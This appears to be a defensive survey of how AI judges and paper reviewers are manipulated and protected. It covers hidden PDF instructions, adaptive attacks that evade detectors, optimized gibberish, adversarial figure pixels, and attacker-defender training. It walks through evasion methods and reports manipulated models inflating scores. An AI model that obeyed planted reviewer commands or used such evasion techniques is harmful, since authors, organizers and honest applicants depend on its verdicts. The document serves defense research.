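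Rewriting becomes manipulation when the text claims more than the evidence supports, when it tells the judge what verdict to reach, or when the author prefers a version only because it scores better. An author who submits a sixth draft for its higher score, knowing that the second was more accurate, has manipulated the reviewer even if every sentence is true. Submitting the sixth draft because it explains the work best is legitimate, but a conference that receives only that draft can't tell which reason the author had.

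## Technical defenses and what each one leaves open

An organization that uses an AI judge can defend it when a file arrives, while the model processes the text, and after the model gives its verdict. Checks on arriving files are easy to run and work well against hidden text, but they don't protect against an author who rewrites a paper's visible text to get a higher score from the model.

### Comparing the file with the page

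*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for instructions a person can't see. It splits a document into blocks and checks whether any block resembles one of ten suspicious phrases, such as a request for a positive review. If one does, the tool renders that part of the page as an image and reads it with OCR. It raises an alarm only if the suspicious words are in the file but missing from the image, so a paper that openly discusses prompt injection passes.

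This comparison works however the author hid the words. The tool caught white type, tiny type, off-page text and altered fonts, and it found the hidden text in all 113 real documents that Murray collected. But Murray found those documents by searching for well-known phrases much like the ones on the tool's list, so the result shows little about how well the tool detects unusual wording.

Murray also ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It raised three alarms, all false. In two cases the OCR misread non-English letters, and in the third it struggled with a passage deliberately set in very small type. ICML's organizers had reported a handful of accepted papers with hidden instructions, so either the authors had removed the instructions from the public versions or the tool missed them. Each paper took about 68 seconds on a laptop. One laptop would need 18 days for the 22,977 papers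 AAAI reviewed for 2026, but a conference could easily split the work among many machines.

Plenty of invisible text is legitimate. *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation* (2025) covers alternative text, which describes an image for people who can't see it, and structural tags, which mark headings and lists. Searchable scans also contain an invisible text layer, and résumé templates can contain leftover text that the applicant never noticed. A tool that flagged every difference between file and page would wrongly flag many innocent people. Murray's tool avoids most of these false alarms by requiring suspicious wording, but it would therefore miss a hidden list of keywords, the usual kind of hidden text in résumés. Deleting all invisible text before scoring would remove such lists, and a mistaken deletion would do very little harm to an honest applicant.

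Another option is to give the model only images of the pages. Zhou and colleagues note that this would have kept their white text away from the AI reviewers. But according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), models that read text from images tend to repeat themselves when a page is blank or unclear, and can produce text for an empty page. Beam's developers added a filter that caught 96.5% of blank pages. Page images also still expose the model to anything an author puts in a figure.

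### Detectors that look for commands

A detector searches for text that resembles an attack, whether or not a person can see it. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested several detectors on one-page PDFs they generated from 14 templates. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, received only the extracted text and caught 25% of the 973 test files with hidden instructions. The researchers' own detector also used evidence from the file, such as off-page positions and invisible type, and missed only two of those files.

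It also raised 78 false alarms among 1,946 harmless files, a rate of 4%. Half of the harmless files were designed to be hard to tell from the attacked ones, and the published accuracy figures imply that nearly all the false alarms came from that half, so ordinary papers might cause fewer. But if the 4% rate held for 20,000 submissions, of which 200 contained hidden instructions, the detector would flag about 200 attacked papers and 790 harmless ones, and someone would have to check them all.

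Thienpreecha and Subramanian also found that a simple model based on word frequencies made no mistakes because it had learned to recognize marker words that their software put around every hidden instruction. Real attackers wouldn't include those markers. The main detector worked without them, but it did poorly on a type of attack left out of its training, in which an acrostic spells out the message. It gave the attacked file a higher score than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

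A short instruction makes up very little of a research paper's text, so Zhao and colleagues split each paper into passages and retrieve those closest in meaning to known attacks. A language model then checks whether each retrieved passage is an instruction or only discusses one. This method caught 92.9% of attacks in their main test, with no false alarms. It also found the hidden text in all 17 of the real arXiv papers they tested from Lin's list, while GPT-4o found it in 11 when asked to inspect the papers directly.

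The choice between the two methods is less clear for paraphrased attacks. The passage search caught all of them but wrongly flagged 5% of clean papers. GPT-4o caught 95% and flagged no clean papers. In the main test, however, a language model used as a detector flagged every clean paper, so the reliability of such detectors seems to depend heavily on how researchers set them up.

### Filters for improbable text

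A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds hard to predict. For *n* tokens with predicted probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of an ordinary phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, so the perplexity is about 4.5. Four tokens of gibberish might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.001, which gives a perplexity of 1,000. A filter with a cutoff of 100 would pass the phrase and reject the gibberish.

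The filter has to examine short passages, because a long document dilutes the gibberish's effect on perplexity. If a paper of 10,000 tokens has a perplexity of 20 and its author replaces 20 of those tokens with the gibberish, the paper's overall perplexity rises only to about 20.2. The perplexity of a 100-token window that includes all the gibberish rises to about 44. But short windows also make equations, code and lists of numbers look suspicious. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they prompted a language model to look for optimized gibberish. The model caught 75% of the attacked papers but wrongly flagged 8% of clean ones, often because of dense technical text.

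Filters that flag improbable text miss fluent attacks. In the product-ranking experiments, text written by an attacking model was about as predictable as ordinary descriptions, so a cutoff strict enough to catch it would also reject many honest listings. Hidden commands in plain English, fake reviews and polished abstracts are hard to filter this way for the same reason.

### Marking the document as data

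A developer can leave suspicious text in place and try to make the model treat everything in the document as information rather than instructions. Spotlighting uses markers to separate the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document so that the model keeps following it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested both defenses on AI agents that used tools. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that an automated search had revised to suit each defense succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before doing what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the planted task appears to be part of that request.

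Simply warning the model is an even weaker defense. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a warning reduced the attack success rate by at most five percentage points and also lowered the scores of clean papers.

Developers can also train the separation into the model. StruQ and Meta SecAlign do this with examples in which the model should answer the user and ignore a planted command. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, including these two, and none withstood strong attacks. OpenAI's more recent training, in which the attacker keeps adapting to the model, has produced better results. But even perfect separation wouldn't stop a false list of skills or an overconfident abstract from influencing the model.

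### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

In the original tests, the reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the 12 defenses, but Nasr and colleagues raised it above 90% for most of them. The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of attacks, or general search methods that nobody had adapted to the defense, so they measured the share of old attacks that a defense stops. A real attacker can write the text after learning how the defense works, and needs only one version that gets through.

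Zhou and colleagues measured this difference on an AI reviewer by having DeepSeek-Chat look for hidden instructions before scoring each paper. It detected 99 of 100 fixed attacks but only 24 of 100 that another model had written to avoid detection, even though that model didn't revise its text after failures. Papers with these evasive instructions scored 8.11 on average, compared with 7.06 for clean papers, and 30 scored more than 1.5 points above their clean score.

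In the fixed test, the average score under attack with the defense on was 7.27, which looks close to normal. But 25 papers scored more than 1.5 points too high and 17 more than 1.5 points too low, so the errors partly canceled out. Zhou and colleagues then used a separate detector and removed whatever it found before scoring the papers. This left three papers too high and none too low. They report the adaptive attack only against the first version of the defense, so it isn't clear how well the second would resist it.

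Repeated attempts make a detector easier to evade. If each version of a text has an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one of 50 versions will pass about 39% of the time. An author who can't query the conference's detector can test versions on a similar one.

Fixed tests are still useful for estimating how well a defense would handle people who copy a phrase from social media, as many of the authors caught in 2025 seem to have done, but the defense would work only until those people changed the wording.

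### Training an attacker and a defender together

In *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the attacks improve during training, which runs in two-stage rounds. The attacker is a small language model that writes persuasive instructions to insert into a paper, and the defender is DeepReviewer-14B, an open model built for peer review.

In the first stage, the attacker writes eight insertions for each paper. The defender reviews the clean paper and each altered version four times, and the attacker's reward is the rise in the average rating. The training compares each reward *r* with the others for the same paper:

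advantage = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the clean paper scores 5.0, and four different insertions result in scores of 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 and 7.5. The rewards are 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5, and the advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. The attacker becomes more likely to write text like the fourth insertion and less likely to write text like the first two.

In the second stage, the improved attacker writes new insertions. For each altered paper, the researchers pair the defender's review of the clean version, *y*⁺, with its review of the altered one, *y*⁻. They then train the defender to prefer *y*⁺ when it receives the altered paper, by minimizing

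loss = −log *σ*(*β*[*g*(*y*⁺) − *g*(*y*⁻)]),

where *g* is how much training has raised the log-probability of a review, *β* is a constant and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The next round begins with an attack on the updated defender. Since the goal is to reproduce the review of the clean paper, the training teaches consistency and doesn't directly correct a bad judgment.

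Xin and colleagues trained the system on 500 NeurIPS papers and tested it on 1,286 ICLR submissions. The table shows the share of reject-worthy papers the system accepted, then the share of accept-worthy papers it rejected.

| Attacker | No defense | One round of training | SafeReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1%; 45.9% | not reported | 29.5%; 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3%; 25.9% | 40.5%; 37.5% | 38.2%; 33.7% |
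| Qwen3-8B | 56.4%; 14.7% | 46.6%; 28.2% | 45.3%; 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6%; 29.5% | 40.6%; 30.4% | 37.0%; 34.4% |

The attack by Qwen3-4B raised wrongful acceptances by about 18 points, and SafeReview undid about 10 of them. Across the three attackers, it undid between 42% and 55% of the increase. With the two Qwen attackers, most of that benefit came from a single round of training, and the repeated contest added only one to four points of protection. SafeReview also ranked papers more accurately under attack and made no more errors than the original on clean papers.

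These attackers had already learned to manipulate reviewers, but they wrote each insertion without feedback on the paper it was added to. An author who could query SafeReview repeatedly might do better.

PromptGuard shows why a defense shouldn't be judged only by the attacks it stops. When the system gave the lowest rating to every paper PromptGuard flagged, it wrongly accepted only 10.6% of weak papers but wrongly rejected 88.1% of good ones.

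A conference that rents a commercial model can't retrain it this way. The attacks also worked on some commercial models without further tuning. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's rate of wrongful acceptances rose from 19.9% to 84.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 32.7% to 51.6%. GPT-5.4 had resisted a well-known hidden command much better in earlier tests.

### When the manipulation is in a figure

Attackers can manipulate a model that receives a paper's figures by changing their pixels. In a June 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues used the gradients of an open model to estimate how a small change to each pixel of an ordinary figure would affect the review. They adjusted the pixels slightly, trimmed any change that exceeded a set limit, and repeated the process. The altered figure looks the same to a person and contains no words to detect.

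The researchers added up eight scores, each out of 10, for qualities such as originality and soundness. On three small open models, the altered figures raised the total by 9 to 14 points, or roughly 1.1 to 1.8 points per score. Figures made for these models also raised the total by 5 to 9 points on open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Resizing and compressing the images, as a submission system might do anyway, left about 73% of the effect. The study doesn't report tests of altered figures on commercial models, so the risk to them is uncertain.

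The passage search can also cover figures. It compares each figure with a database of known visual attacks, and it caught 90.3% of the altered ones. The study gives the false-alarm rate as 0.10 without a clear unit, so the rate could be 0.1% or 10%. The difference matters a great deal to a conference with 20,000 submissions. The search also relies on examples of earlier attacks, so a new kind of pattern might get past it.

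### Asking several models, several times

An organizer can ask several models for a score, hoping that text written to manipulate one will fail on the others. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 papers by tuning hidden instructions on each of three models and then trying them on all three.

| Hidden text tuned on | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 | Median | Gap between highest and lowest |
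|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden text | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 | 7.03 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 8.82 | 10.00 | 5.88 | 8.82 | 4.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.00 | 9.84 | 6.77 | 9.84 | 3.23 |
| GPT-5 | 9.12 | 9.78 | 7.96 | 9.12 | 1.82 |

Taking the median wouldn't have protected the verdict in any of these cases, because the text always swayed two of the three models. Disagreement among the models would have been a better warning sign. The gap between the highest and lowest scores roughly tripled for text tuned on DeepSeek-Chat, but it grew by only half a point for text tuned on GPT-5, the most resistant model. A panel therefore works best if its most resistant model can trigger a closer look, though an attacker who tunes text on that model can still defeat the panel. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that AI reviews overlap with one another more than human reviews do, so the models can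 share ordinary errors too.

Repeating a review with the same model reduces random variation but not bias. Agreement between the runs can even be a sign of manipulation. Xin and colleagues examined 140 papers on which SafeReview later succeeded, and found that the attack had cut the standard deviation of the four ratings from 0.88 to 0.09. Usually all four reviewers gave the same score, most often a 6, which is just enough for acceptance. The wording of the reviews varied as much as before, so an editor would see four apparently separate opinions.

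Gharami and colleagues propose a defense that first compares a document's extracted text with OCR output. It then makes small changes to the model's input, such as paraphrasing or reordering it, and rejects the document if the model's output changes too much on average. They expect a planted instruction to stop working when its wording changes. But an instruction that survives the changes may make the output more stable than usual, and the document would then pass the test.

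Shuffling the order of products is easy and worth doing even without attackers. But the coffee-machine experiments showed that it doesn't stop text that an attacker has optimized for many orderings.

### Checking evidence, and who makes the decision

A claim that a table contradicts the text is easier to check than an overall score. Teo and colleagues argue that AI reviewers should mainly help people find such errors. To test how well they can do this, the researchers inserted 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 conference papers, altering anything from a main claim to a minor detail. An organizer can also make a model's answers easier to check by fixing the criteria in advance and requiring the model to cite the passage or result that supports each answer.

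In a controlled study by Wang and colleagues, access to code, logs and records of program runs raised audit accuracy from 55% to 82%. Checking these materials is one of the few defenses that address visible rewriting, because a more confident abstract doesn't change what the code produced. However, it takes more time, and many papers have no code to run. The author also supplies the code and logs, so the auditor has to treat them as untrusted too.

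A human decision offers less protection if the person has read a biased AI review first. Suppose an editor would give a paper a 4, and a manipulated AI gives it a 7. If the editor reads the AI review before scoring and moves a third of the way toward it, the editor's score becomes 5. Averaging the two scores then gives 6 instead of 5.5, because the AI has influenced the result twice. In an experiment, inflated reviews shifted people's editorial recommendations toward acceptance.

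The editor can be more independent by recording a score and reasons before opening the AI review, then explaining any change. This takes longer than approving a finished review, and organizations usually adopt AI to save time. How people and AI divide the work matters even without an attack. In a randomized study cited by Wang and colleagues, 103 teams checked whether published research could be reproduced. Human-only teams succeeded 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams about 37%. The human-only teams also found more coding errors.

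### Which defenses work against which manipulation

Each rating below combines the test results with how the defense works. Few researchers have tested these defenses against visible rewriting.

| Defense | Hidden instructions | Optimized text sequences | Presentation-only rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the file with the page | Strong if the text is invisible | Helps only if the sequence is invisible | None |
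| Use only page images | Strong against text-layer tricks; none against words in figures | Helps only if the sequence is invisible | None |
| Detect commands | Strong against familiar wording, weak against adapted wording | Depends on the detector | None |
| Filter by perplexity | Weak, since most commands are fluent | Strong against gibberish, weak against fluent text | None |
| Separate instructions from data | Good against crude commands, uncertain against adapted ones | Uncertain | None |
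| SafeReview | Partial | Untested | Untested |
| Use several models and shuffle lists | Partial | Partial, because some text transfers between models | Partial, because gains shrink on other models |
| Check claims against code and data | Partial, if the checker resists planted commands | Partial, under the same condition | The most promising option |
| Have a person score first | Strong | Strong against gibberish, weaker against fake reviews | Partial, because framing also influences people |
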